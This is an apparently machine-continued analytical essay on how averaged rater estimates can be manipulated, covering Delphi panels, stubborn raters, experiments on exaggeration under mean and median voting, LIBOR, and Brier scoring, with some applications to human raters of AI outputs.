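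In the Gaussian example with five raters, the minimal pivot has an expected squared error of 0.175 and the neutral pivot 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the plain mean. With 50 raters, the neutral pivot has the lower error, at 0.02 compared with 0.07 for the minimal pivot.

Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve experiments. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) in five of them.

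| Task | Mean | Median | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 437 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 9.13 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Biased coins, all raters with private evidence | 7.53 | 7.84 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Trivia, last of five difficulty levels | 0.460 | 0.466 | 0.440 | 0.422 |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The neutral pivot had a smaller error than the mean in all twelve experiments. The reduction ranged from less than 1% for the basketball games to 30% for the coins, where the experimenters created the mixture of shared and private evidence that the method assumes. The median did worse than the mean in ten of the twelve.

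Pivoting may help less with rare events. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, it worked best for nearly fair coins and less well for coins that almost always landed on the same side. Palley and Soll suspect that some participants assumed coins were fair, which pulled both of their answers toward 50.

These corrections also give a dishonest rater more influence. If the overseer takes the plain mean of five reports, a rater who raises her estimate by one point raises the result by 0.2 points. With the neutral pivot, the same change raises it by 0.6 points, and she can add another 0.4 by lowering her prediction of the others' average by one point.

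Asking for reasons can solve the problem more directly. If the five raters in the Gaussian example told each other their signals, they would all believe the best estimate and could report it honestly. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models experts who report one after another to a supervisor. Explanations let the supervisor see which evidence is new and ignore what earlier experts already contributed. Each expert's pay depends on how much her report improves the supervisor's forecast. Explaining takes effort, so the supervisor must commit to ignoring any report without reasons. The paper proves that reporting honest beliefs and reasons is then an equilibrium. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) proposes a play-money prediction market linked to a chat and shows that it has an equilibrium in which experts share their private information directly.

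### When a rater is sure the others are wrong

The good equilibrium depends on raters treating each other's reports as evidence. A rater who is certain that her colleagues know nothing useful may also want an accurate average, but to her an accurate average is one that equals her own belief. Her expected loss is the squared distance between the average and her belief, plus a constant she cannot change, so her best response is the same as that of a rater with a fixed target. If all five raters in the running example were this certain, they would end up with the same extreme reports as before, even though each of them wants an accurate average.

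How a rater responds to her colleagues' reports depends on whether she trusts them. Suppose a rater in the Gaussian example sees her four colleagues' honest reports, which total B, before she gives her own. If she trusts them, her best estimate is (s + 2B)/6, and she reports 5s/6 + 2B/3 to bring the average to that value. If she dismisses them, she wants the average to be s/2 and reports 2.5s − B. If B rises by three points, she raises her report by two points if she trusts them and lowers it by three if she does not.

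An overseer who sees only one set of reports cannot observe this difference. Suppose public information is at 20, the fourth rater's private evidence is at 50, and she reports 45. She would report this in the cooperative equilibrium. It is also her honest belief if she thinks her evidence is five times as reliable as the public information. And it is her best response if she wants an average of 34 and her honest colleagues' reports total 125.

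A record of past outcomes can mislead the overseer. Raters who follow the cooperative equilibrium look overconfident, because on average the truth is only 60% as far from the prior as their reports are. If the overseer penalised them for this, they would go back to reporting their beliefs, and the average would become less accurate.

Asking raters to predict each other's answers reveals more about their evidence. In an example from *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024), one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70% and another at 30%, and we know that one of them has seen all the other's evidence and more. The forecasts alone don't show which one, but if each expects the other to say 30%, the forecaster who said 70% is better informed. Kong also considers two forecasters whose evidence is independent once the outcome is known. With forecasts alone, no rule can guarantee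 a squared distance from the ideal forecast below 0.0225, or 15 percentage points. With the predictions as well, one of Kong's rules lowers the guaranteed limit to about 0.0026, or five points. These results assume honest answers, but a rater with a fixed target could choose her prediction to suit her purpose.

Watching raters revise their reports over several rounds would show who learns from colleagues and who pushes back against them. But it would not distinguish a rater who is sincerely certain of a value from one who wants the average to equal that value for other reasons, because both have the same best response to anything their colleagues report. To tell them apart, the overseer has to look at the evidence each rater can produce and what each stands to gain.

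## Does it pay to hold one's ground when estimates are revised in rounds?

Some panels let members see each other's estimates and revise their own before the final average is calculated. Besides exaggerating, a rater who wants a particular result can then hold her ground. She repeats an earlier report, even though the others' reports give her reason to revise it, and waits for her colleagues to move toward her. This is harder to detect than exaggeration, which requires a false report from the start, because her first report can be exactly what she believes.

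### How a Delphi panel works

The best-known procedure with rounds is Delphi, which Saeri and colleagues used for their survey of AI risks. Researchers at the American research organisation RAND created it in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*. The organisers choose the experts and send them a questionnaire, and each expert answers it and explains her answers. Rounds of anonymous feedback and revision follow until the answers stop changing, the group reaches a consensus or the planned number of rounds is complete.

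Norman Dalkey, one of the inventors of the Delphi method, saw it as a remedy for the faults of committee meetings. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) writes that anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals and that summarized feedback cuts out irrelevant talk. The group's answer is a statistic such as the median, so the experts never have to agree. They can revise their answers in later rounds or keep their first answer to the end.

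### What happens if one rater never moves?

The simplest model of revision in rounds is repeated averaging, also known as the DeGroot model after a 1974 paper. *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks* (2023) traces the idea back to work by French and Harary in the 1950s. In each round, rater i replaces her estimate with a weighted average of everyone's latest estimates:

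new xᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that rater i gives to rater j's estimate, and each rater's weights add up to 1. If all raters influence each other, directly or indirectly, and their opinions do not cycle, they end up agreeing on a weighted average of their first estimates.

A rater who never revises her estimate gives it a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) calls such a person stubborn. A single stubborn rater who influences all the others eventually brings them to her estimate. If several stubborn raters disagree, the group never reaches a consensus, and its final estimates depend only on theirs.

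The five raters' honest estimates are 5, 10, 20, 35 and 90, with a mean of 32. Suppose the organisers show them the mean after each round and each rater moves halfway toward it. After one revision the estimates are 18.5, 21, 26, 33.5 and 61, which are closer together but still have a mean of 32. If the fifth rater stays at 90 while the others revise as before, the mean rises to 37.8. The others then move halfway toward 37.8, which raises the mean to 43.0, and with further rounds the mean approaches 90.

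| Revisions so far | Everyone revises | Fifth rater stays at 90 | Fifth rater stays at 90, others keep some attachment to their first estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 32 | 43.0 | 40.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 51.9 | 41.4 |
| 10 | 32 | 69.8 | 41.7 |
| In the long run | 32 | 90 | 41.7 |

The third column follows a simple rule. If each of the other raters on a panel of n raters moves a fraction a of the way to the mean, the mean moves a/n of the way to the stubborn rater's estimate. In the example this is 0.5/5, or 10% per round. The smallest panel in the Delphi study of AI risks had 34 raters, so with the same a it would be about 1.5%, and one revision would raise a mean of 32 by less than a point. A lone rater therefore gains little by holding her ground on a large panel with few rounds.

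A rater who repeats the same report while the others move halfway to the mean at each revision effectively gains weight in the average. If the fifth rater does this, the weight of that report rises from 20% in the first average to 28% after one revision and 35% after two. A rater with a moderate target then needs to exaggerate less. To bring the average to 35 in a single round, the fourth rater had to report 50. If she repeats her report through one revision, about 45 is enough.

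The mean tends to 90 only if the other raters keep yielding and do not discount a colleague who never moves. In the model of *Consensus as a Nash Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game* (2017), a leader influences the other agents but ignores them, and an agent's opinion converges to the leader's only if that agent has no attachment to her own first opinion. In the last column of the table, colleagues do have such an attachment. Each always gives half the weight to the latest mean and half to her own first estimate, and the mean never rises above 41.7.

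Colleagues can also respond by refusing to move. If the first rater stays at 5 while the fifth stays at 90, the other three and the mean converge to 47.5, midway between the two. If nobody moves, the mean stays at 32 and the raters have the same reason to exaggerate as in a single round.

In a Delphi study that shows only the group's mean, panelists can't discount a stubborn colleague, because they see the number rise but can't tell that one person is holding out. Showing the median instead protects the panel better. In the example, the median is 20. If the first four raters move halfway toward it in every round, it stays at 20 whatever the fifth rater does, and the mean never rises above 34.

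### How panelists respond to feedback

In 1968, Dalkey and colleagues tested Delphi on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They asked almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Each group had 11 to 30 members, who saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers between rounds. From the first round to the second, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so when it changed, it improved 64% of the time. Groups that answered again without feedback did not improve.

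Dalkey attributes much of the improvement to the "holdouts", the students who kept their answers. They had been more accurate in the first round than the students who changed theirs. When the others moved toward the middle of the group, the average shifted toward the holdouts, and so usually toward the truth.

This is the best experimental argument for letting panelists hold their ground, but it doesn't apply to a holdout like the fifth rater. Dalkey's holdouts tended to be close to the median, and the further a student was from it, the more likely she was to change her answer. The students also moved much more strongly toward the median than toward the truth. Dalkey concluded that they had converged too much, because the gain in accuracy was small compared with the loss of spread.

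Other experiments also favour Delphi. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed studies that compared it with other methods. Delphi did better than combining estimates from people who had not interacted in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties. They warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original concept, which makes the results hard to generalise.

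In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) had students estimate 16 quantities, such as the height of the tallest building. Some worked alone throughout. Others gave a first estimate, chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then gave a second estimate in private. Individual estimates became significantly more accurate after discussion on 12 of the 16 questions, while the estimates of students who worked alone improved on none. Paying students for their group's accuracy instead of their own did not change these counts.

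However, more accurate individuals do not necessarily produce a more accurate average. If the true value in the running example were 32, everyone who moved halfway to the mean would halve her error, but the mean would stay the same. Gürçay and colleagues designed their study partly in response to a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, who found that feedback on other people's estimates made groups no more accurate than independent ones. Gürçay and colleagues suggest that estimates given without reasons may have offered too little to learn from.

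Professional panels move less uniformly than the model assumes. Khodyakov and Chen (2020), in *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, analysed two online panels with 55 participants, who answered 38 questions before and after an online discussion. Of the 1,846 responses, 28% moved toward the group's median, 19% moved away from it, and 53% did not change. So about two in five changes increased the distance to the group. Some of the unchanged responses were presumably near the median already, so the panelists had no reason to move them.

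People can be reluctant to revise their answers even when most others disagree with them. In an experiment reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), 252 participants answered ten yes-or-no questions about coming events. The experimenters then showed them 6 to 18 other answers with reasons, always chosen so that two-thirds of the answers contradicted the participant's own. Participants changed at most a little over one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve overall.

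The participants weren't necessarily wrong to hold their ground. The majority opposed everyone, including those who were right, so its size wasn't evidence of which answer was right. Most participants were right at first on eight of the ten questions and they were evenly split on the other two, so they would have been less accurate if they had all followed the majority.

### Confidence or strategy?

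Raters who hold their ground may be confident, stubborn or strategic. Gürçay and colleagues propose a model in which confidence alone explains how far a person moves:

second estimate = (c/n) × first estimate + (1 − c/n) × group median

Here n is the size of the group, and c is the number of other members the person expects to do worse than her. If the fifth rater thinks all four colleagues will do worse, the model predicts that she moves only from 90 to 76. She may be overconfident but is not trying to steer the result, though an organiser could easily suspect her of it.

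The evidence is mixed on whether confident people are more likely to hold their ground. Bolger and colleagues report that in an earlier study of people forecasting Australian rules football, those with less confidence were more likely to change their forecasts. In their own experiment, initial confidence did not predict change, but a higher score on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking did. These participants had no reason to want a particular answer, so people commonly hold their ground without any strategic motive.

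Confidence does not reliably identify the people who should hold their ground. In Dalkey's experiments, the students who rated themselves most competent on a question were no more accurate than the whole group. Bolger and Wright warn in *Improving the Delphi process* that other panelists may read confidence as a sign of status when it is not a valid sign of expertise.

To separate strategy from confidence, an experiment would have to give raters the same evidence, pay some for accuracy and others for a particular result, and compare how the two groups revise their estimates. None of the Delphi experiments described here did this. Studies of real panels whose members had a stake in the result are also rare. *Self Interest and Scientists* (2016) examined Russian and Japanese surveys of experts on research priorities. It found that, under certain circumstances, the experts' answers shifted over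 time in favour of their own interests.

A larger study is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove it. Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, analysed five national surveys about future technology in Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Russia. Between the first and second rounds, the experts' ratings of each topic's importance shifted systematically and, in most cases, became more spread out. The shift was upward, according to *Delphi Paradox*, a summary by the researchers' university, HSE. Researchers have an interest in making their own field look important, but there are other explanations. For example, the experts who return for a second round may care more about the topic.

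In Japan's own analysis, *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found by contrast that repeating the questions narrowed the range of answers on about half of the topics. Those answers were estimates of when a development will happen, whereas the shift Sokolov and colleagues found was in ratings of importance, which are closer to value judgments. Dalkey had already noted that people converge very little when they state personal values. For AI oversight, this suggests that a panel may converge more readily on when a capability will arrive than on how much its risks matter.

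A stake in the outcome can also influence what people believe, as well as what they report. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* lists desirability bias, the tendency to think that what one wants is more likely, among the biases that affect panelists' first estimates. A rater with this bias would hold her ground at a value that suits her because she sincerely believes it.

### The case for holding one's ground

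When a panelist revises toward the group, others can no longer see what she thought before. If all five raters in the example move halfway to the mean, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 85 points to 42.5. Anyone who sees only the second round might think the panel was fairly close to agreement, although nobody has produced new evidence.

*Group Biases in Long-Term Policy Design* describes research on how measurements of physical constants changed over several decades. The measurements leaned toward the values accepted at the time, and scientists' estimates of their errors were on average only half the size of the real errors. If people defer to an accepted number, so that each new measurement leans toward the old value, a mistake takes longer to correct.

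Philosophers disagree about whether people should change their view when an equally well-informed colleague reaches a different conclusion. Lalumera (2015) sets out the main positions in *Overcoming Expert Disagreement In A Delphi Process*. Conciliatory philosophers argue that both should change their views, since each is equally likely to be mistaken. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that two experts can reasonably apply different standards to the same evidence. Lalumera finds that moderate conciliatory views describe Delphi better, but adds that panelists may accept the group's answer as a basis for action while privately keeping their own belief. Panelists may therefore still disagree after their reports converge.

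Whether holding one's ground makes the average more accurate depends on how good the rater's evidence is. Suppose five raters have independent errors, and the one who holds her ground has half the error variance of each colleague. The most accurate average would give her a weight of one-third. If the others move halfway to the mean in each round, her weight is 28% after one revision and 35% after two, so holding her ground helps. But her weight keeps growing, and from the fourth revision on, the average is less accurate than if nobody had revised. If she is no better informed than the others, every revision makes the average less accurate.

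Some forecasters avoid the choice between revising and holding by reporting two numbers. One is their independent impression, based only on their own evidence and reasoning, and the other is their all-things-considered view, which also takes into account what other people think. The fifth rater could honestly report 90 as her independent impression and 61 as her all-things-considered view.

The organisers have to say whether they want raters' independent impressions or their revised views. If the first four raters report their revised views and the fifth reports her independent impression, the average is 37.8, the same as if she had held her ground on purpose. If all five report their independent impressions, or all five report their revised views, the average is 32.

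### What organisers can do

The simplest protection is to collect a first estimate from every rater before anyone sees feedback. If the organiser averages only these first estimates, raters gain nothing by holding their ground. But the average then leaves out whatever the raters learn from each other. The single-round incentives to exaggerate also return, and shared evidence again counts more than once.

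Organisers have more options if they record both the first and the last estimates. In the example, they would see that the mean rose from 32 to 43 in two revisions and that only the fifth rater had not moved. They could then ask whether she had given her colleagues any reason to move so far towards her estimate. Comparing the estimates would show how much influence she had, but not whether she deserved it. Raters who know that organisers will compare their estimates could also make a small concession in each round to look open-minded.

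Anonymity protects a junior employee from a powerful colleague, but it also prevents panelists from noticing that someone who won't revise their estimate has a stake in the result, such as a job at the company under review. Organisers can partly solve this problem by keeping panelists anonymous to each other, recording their interests privately, and reporting the result with and without the raters who have a stake. Anonymity also doesn't remove the pressure to agree. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants saw only a summary of the group's answers, and it still influenced them substantially.

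Asking for reasons seems the most direct way to distinguish evidence from insistence, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain. Dalkey found no benefit when groups of students saw written reasons as well as the median and quartiles, although the students had only opinions to share, not new facts. In the experiment by Bolger and colleagues, showing participants a wider variety of reasons did not make their revisions more accurate. Khodyakov and Chen found that how actively panelists took part in the discussion helped predict whether they changed their answers and in which direction.

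Reasons may be more useful to the organisers than to the panel. A rater who holds her ground because of a failed safety test can describe the test, and someone else can repeat it. HSE's account of the surveys recommends analysing dissenting opinions and counterarguments instead of mechanically averaging them. The organisers would then find out why the fifth rater believes 90 before deciding how much weight to give her estimate.

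## Do people exaggerate when their reports are averaged?

In laboratory experiments, people whose pay depends on the average report often exaggerate, and they do so more with practice. Outside the laboratory, people seem to exaggerate much less unless they have a lot to gain.

In all the experiments, each participant receives a target and earns more the closer the group's result comes to it. Because the experimenters choose the targets, they can tell an exaggerated report from an honest one, which the organiser of a real panel can seldom do.

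In Marchese and Montefiori's *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (2011), participants voted on the quantity of a public good, and the mean of their votes set the quantity. Renault and Trannoy describe the findings as showing no strong misrepresentation, while Puppe and Rollmann cite them as support for the theory, at least where the best strategy is easy to find. Both readings can be right, because if only some people exaggerate, the average will fall between the honest and the strategic one.

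### Twenty-one people on a line

De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, tested the mean rule on 168 students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, in groups of 21. Each student had a target from 0 to 20 and chose a number in the same range. She earned 20 points minus the distance between her target and the average of the group's numbers, with each point worth 15 cents. Each student played 25 rounds and was paid for five of them, drawn at random.

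In equilibrium, everyone with a target below 10 reports 0 and everyone with a target above 10 reports 20. Even a student with a target of 9 should report 0. If the other 20 students average 10, their reports total 200, and bringing the average to 9 would take a report of 21 × 9 − 200 = −11.

Students gave the predicted extreme report 44% of the time and reported their own target only 9% of the time. The other reports, nearly half, matched neither exactly. These figures leave out targets of 0, 10 and 20, for which the honest and strategic reports are the same.

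Exaggerating earned students very little, so it is striking that so many did it. If the others averaged 10, a student with a target of 9 gained 0.43 points by reporting 0 instead of 9, or about 6 cents if that round counted. A student with a target of 3 gained about 2 cents.

Students with targets near the ends of the scale exaggerated most. Those within three points of an end gave the extreme report 58% of the time, compared with 23% for those within two points of the middle. Students' guesses about the average did not depend on their targets, so they don't explain the difference. Risk is a likelier reason, because a student with a target of 3 can be almost certain that the average will be too high for her, whereas a student with a target of 9 can't. If the average turns out to be 8, reporting 0 will have moved it further from the second student's target.

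Practice made a large difference. In the first five rounds, when students did not see the results, about a quarter of reports were strategic. In later rounds, they saw the average after every round and kept the same target for five rounds at a time. The table shows how often students gave the extreme report in the version of the experiment where they did not know how the targets were distributed.

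| Rounds with the same target | First two rounds | Last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First set of five | 30% | 51% |
| Second set of five | 39% | 60% |
| Third set of five | 46% | 58% |

The students did slightly worse each time the target changed, which suggests that some had learned what worked for one target but not the general principle.

Knowing more about the others' targets hardly mattered overall. In one version of the experiment, students knew that each number from 0 to 20 was the target of exactly one person. In the other, they knew only that several people might share a target. The share of strategic reports was 44% in both.

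The average ended up close to 10 in the last round of each set. Honest reports would have given the same result, because the targets were spread evenly over the scale. As in the theory, exaggeration on both sides largely cancelled out. The exaggeration would have mattered little to an organiser who wanted only the average, but it would have badly misled one who wanted to know what individual students preferred.

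### Five people and three projects

The calculation is harder when raters must divide a total among several options, as the experts did in the Delphi study of AI risks. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), 120 participants, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the mean, and the other half used a normalized median, which takes the median for each project and then scales the three medians so that they add up to 100.

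A participant's pay depended on d, the total number of units by which the result differed from her target across the three projects:

payoff = 10 + 760 / (4 + d)

She earned 200 units, or two euros, for a perfect match, but only 105 if d was 4 and about 64 if it was 10. Puppe and Rollmann made the payoff fall this steeply to give participants a strong reason to look for the best report. Each group worked with three of four sets of targets. For each set, participants voted five times without knowing each other's targets and three times knowing them all.

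Under the mean rule, honest voting soon became rare. In the first round, 21% of votes matched the participant's target, excluding the one role in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy. By the fifth round only 2% did, even though participants still did not know each other's targets. Over the whole experiment, 36% of votes matched the equilibrium strategy exactly, which usually meant giving all 100 units to one project, and 49% came close. Participants matched the equilibrium strategy more often once they knew each other's targets.

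They did much worse when the best strategy was less obvious. In one of the four sets of targets, two of the five participants had to give everything to a project other than their favourite, because the others were already giving their favourite more than enough. Only 11% of votes in that set matched the equilibrium. But 28% were the best response to the previous round's result, which means many participants were adjusting sensibly without working out the equilibrium.

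The normalized median also leaves some room for manipulation. Suppose the five targets are (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). The medians are 10, 10 and 60, which add up to 80, so the rule scales them up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. The first participant can get exactly what she wants by reporting (35, 35, 30), which asks for only half of what she wants for her favourite project. The medians become 10, 10 and 30, and doubling them gives 20, 20 and 60. None of the participants in this position found this strategy.

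### Which rule gave better results?

Puppe and Rollmann chose the targets so that both rules would give the same result in equilibrium, so any difference between them must come from how people actually behaved. In the table, a result is efficient if no change could make it better for one participant without making it worse for another.

| | Mean | Normalized median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 6% | 19% |
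| Average payoff, targets unknown | 32.8 | 36.8 |
| Average payoff, targets known | 34.2 | 43.4 |
| Efficient results, targets unknown | 73% | 69% |
| Efficient results, targets known | 65% | 89% |

The median did better on most measures, but the steep payoff helped it. With the five targets above, group members earn an average of 57 units each if the result exactly matches the first participant's target, but only about 38 if it misses her target by 4. A median often exactly matches somebody's target, while an average of five numbers rarely does. When Puppe and Rollmann compared the rules by the plain distance between results and targets, the median still did better, but the difference was only just significant.

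The median did not make people honest either. Most participants could not affect the result by changing their vote slightly, so an honest vote earned them no more than many dishonest ones. Some wrote in the questionnaire that they had tried to irritate the others. De Sinopoli and colleagues found much the same when they repeated their experiment with a median and 84 new students. Only about 20% of reports were honest, which was more than under the mean, but the share did not grow with practice and the results did not settle near 10. Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023), in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, found that people also keep exaggerating under a trimmed average unless the trimming is extreme.

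### A vote on real projects

Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, report a field experiment on the same question, run in July 2017 at the same university as their laboratory study. They invited 510 students, in 30 groups of 17, to divide a donation of 100 euros per group between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups used the mean and half used the median. The students were not paid. In all, 140 of them voted, an average of 4.9 per group under the mean rule and 4.4 under the median rule.

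Neither the typical vote nor the spread of the votes differed significantly between the mean and median rules. If the students had voted as people did in the laboratory, their votes would have been more extreme under the mean rule. Across both rules, about a fifth of the voters gave everything, or all but one euro, to a single project, though a student who cared only about bicycles could honestly vote that way. The workshop received an average of 65 euros under the mean rule and 70 under the median rule, also not a significant difference.

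In a questionnaire about their votes, 5 of the 74 students who voted under the mean rule said they had not voted for the division they really wanted. One wanted 85 euros for the workshop, expected a result of 51, and voted for 100. Another wanted an even split, expected a result of 50, and gave the workshop nothing. This student expected eight others to vote, and a vote of zero would bring the average to 50 if those eight averaged about 56. Four of the five had moved their votes in the direction that served their aims. The fifth thought an even split would be fairest but voted for 80 because he did not expect to use the garden.

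Six of 66 voters admitted misreporting under the median rule, where it seldom helps. So the few admitted misreports under the mean rule aren't good evidence that averaging causes people to exaggerate. Some students may have misreported without admitting it. But if the mean rule had led many to exaggerate, their votes should have been more extreme than those under the median rule. With only 15 groups per rule, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as in the laboratory.

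### Why did the students hold back?

Low stakes may not explain the result in Karlsruhe. No student's own money depended on the vote there, but voters expected about nine people in their group to take part, so a student who voted for 100 euros instead of 70 could expect to move more than three euros to her favourite project. The students in Milan exaggerated for a few cents of their own. A student in Karlsruhe may have cared less about three euros for a workshop than about six cents for herself, but that isn't obvious.

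Doubt about what others want can't explain much of the difference either. In the laboratory, people exaggerated even when they didn't know each other's targets. The students in the field experiment also had some idea of what to expect, since on average they guessed the workshop would get about 62 euros, which was not far off.

Difficulty and lack of practice probably matter more. The field experiment had a single vote and no feedback, whereas laboratory participants improved over several rounds. But practice can't be the whole explanation, because even in the first round of the Karlsruhe laboratory experiment, only about a fifth of votes under the mean rule were honest. In the field, 93% of voters said they had voted honestly.

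The remaining difference may come from what a report means to the person who gives it. De Sinopoli and colleagues avoided any mention of voting in their instructions, so a student who received the number 7 and typed 0 was making a move in a game without claiming to believe in 0. The Karlsruhe students were stating a real opinion about what their campus should have, so a false vote was closer to a lie. This fits the earlier calculation in which a mild dislike of lying sharply reduced exaggeration. The Milan data offer a further hint, since women exaggerated less than men. De Sinopoli and colleagues suggest that women may be more averse to lying, but they did not test this. An experiment comparing assigned targets with real opinions, using the same people and the same stakes, would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have run one.

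### Judges who favour their compatriots

Sports judges are raters who clearly care about the result. In 2006 the economist Eric Zitzewitz analysed scores from figure skating and ski jumping and found that judges gave athletes from their own country higher scores than the other judges did. This alone doesn't show that they exaggerated, because a judge may honestly prefer the style she grew up with or be carried away by national pride. But the bias also varied with the stakes and with how closely outsiders were watching, which is harder to explain as an honest difference in taste.

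In ski jumping, the other judges tended to give an athlete lower marks when one of the athlete's compatriots was on the panel, as if to cancel the expected bias. This is also misreporting, but it brings the result closer to what an unbiased panel would give. In figure skating, Zitzewitz found signs that judges traded votes. A judge in such a deal inflates a foreign skater's score in return for a higher score for her own country's skater. The theory that raters misreport to move an average towards their own target does not explain that inflated score, because she doesn't care how the foreign skater does.

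Skating is also a poor test of the mean rule. At the time, the result depended on how judges ranked the skaters, not on the average of their marks. Marks have since been averaged, but with the highest and lowest dropped, and Statistics By Jim's *What is a Trimmed Mean?* uses Olympic skating as its example of this method. The reform, which followed vote-trading scandals, also hid which judge gave which mark. Zitzewitz later found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reform.

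### Banks that submitted false rates

The clearest case of exaggeration to move an average is LIBOR, although it too was a trimmed mean. In 2012 British and American regulators penalised Barclays after finding that its traders had asked the staff who submitted the bank's borrowing rates to raise or lower them to benefit the traders' positions. These requests show what the submitters were trying to achieve, which is evidence that other cases lack.

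The incentive was also far larger than in any experiment. For years the dollar panel had 16 banks, and the benchmark was the average of the middle eight rates. A bank in the middle group could raise the benchmark by 0.01 percentage points if it raised its own rate by 0.08 points and stayed in that group. That change is worth $250,000 over three months on a position of $10 billion.

During the financial crisis, Barclays also submitted rates that were too low to avoid looking weak, rather than to move the benchmark. Its own rate was published, so it would have had the same reason to understate its costs even if nobody had calculated an average. The two motives can be impossible to tell apart from the rates alone.

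### Extreme reviews

Online ratings tend to cluster at one and five stars. Reviewers who exaggerate to move the average would produce this pattern, but most of it could come from who chooses to post. In 2006 Hu, Pavlou and Zhang asked students to rate an album whose Amazon ratings were mostly very high or very low, and the students' ratings clustered around the middle. Evidently, people with lukewarm opinions rarely post them.

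Self-selection can also make reviewers seem to be correcting the average. Wu and Huberman (2008) found that when reviewing takes effort and earlier ratings are visible, new reviewers tend to disagree with earlier ones. Someone who thinks a product deserves three stars has more reason to write a review when its average is 4.5 than when it is 3. If she gives it three stars, she moves the average toward her view without exaggerating.

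She exaggerates only if she gives one star when she thinks three is right, and a public rating doesn't show what she thinks. Exaggerating would also achieve very little. If 99 earlier reviews average 4.5, a three-star rating lowers the average to 4.485 and a one-star rating lowers it to 4.465. Some reviewers surely exaggerate anyway, out of anger or because they overestimate their influence, as most of the Karlsruhe voters did.

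### What carries over to people who rate AI outputs?

The laboratory results apply most directly to raters who want a particular result, know that their scores will be averaged, and see the average often enough to learn from it. An AI company's employees might fit this description if they score its model every week and their bonuses depend on the average. Campaigners who rate answers on a political topic they care about might too. The experiments suggest that such raters would need only a few rounds of feedback to learn to exaggerate, and that hiding the other raters' views from them would not stop them.

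A contractor who is paid for each answer she scores has neither the motive nor the feedback that participants had in the laboratory, if her pay doesn't depend on the average and she never sees it. She is more likely to hurry, or to guess what her supervisor wants to see. Hurrying may even favour honesty. *Voting under time pressure* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2022) found that people with little time voted more sincerely when each could name only one favourite, but that time pressure made no difference when they could approve of several options. Neither of these voting rules averages people's reports, however.

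The experiments with assigned targets also provide little evidence about raters who are trying to estimate something true. The participants in Milan and Karlsruhe had preferences, and there was no correct answer to find. Peker's coin-flipping experiments are closer to judging whether an AI system's answer is accurate. In those experiments, people who were paid for the accuracy of the group's average exaggerated by only a few points.

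An overseer who suspects exaggeration could copy the design of the Karlsruhe field experiment. She would tell a random half of her raters that she will average their scores, and tell the rest that she will take the median. Honest bias, pride and haste should affect both groups equally, so if scores are more extreme in the group told about averaging, the averaging is the likely cause.

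## Does paying for accuracy restore honest reports?

In the laboratory, people exaggerated because their pay rose as the average came closer to their target. An overseer can avoid this by paying each rater for the accuracy of her own report. A rater who cares only about this pay does best by reporting honestly. But raters may also care about the average, compete for a prize, make deals with each other or use good scores to gain influence, and any of these can lead them to misreport again.

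### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score pays 1 − (r − y)² for a report r and an outcome y of 1 or 0. A rater who believes that the probability is p expects to earn

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term on the right contains her report. It is zero if she reports p and lowers her expected score if she reports anything else, so she does best by reporting p. The other raters' reports do not appear, so the overseer's later averaging does not affect her score. If the five raters in the running example care only about their Brier scores, they report 5, 10, 20, 35 and 90, and the average is 32. But the proof requires an outcome to compare the reports with, which many judgments of AI systems lack.

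Suppose the overseer penalizes the plain distance between report and outcome instead of the squared distance. The expected penalty is then p + (1 − 2p)r, which is a straight line in r, so a rater minimizes it by reporting 0 if she thinks the event is less likely than not, and 100 if she thinks it is more likely. The first four raters would report 0, the fifth would report 100, and the average would be 20.

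The squared penalty has a weakness too, because it is so small for reports near the truth that even a modest outside motive can outweigh it. If a perfect score is worth $100, a misreport of five points costs a rater only 25 cents in expectation, and one of ten points costs $1.

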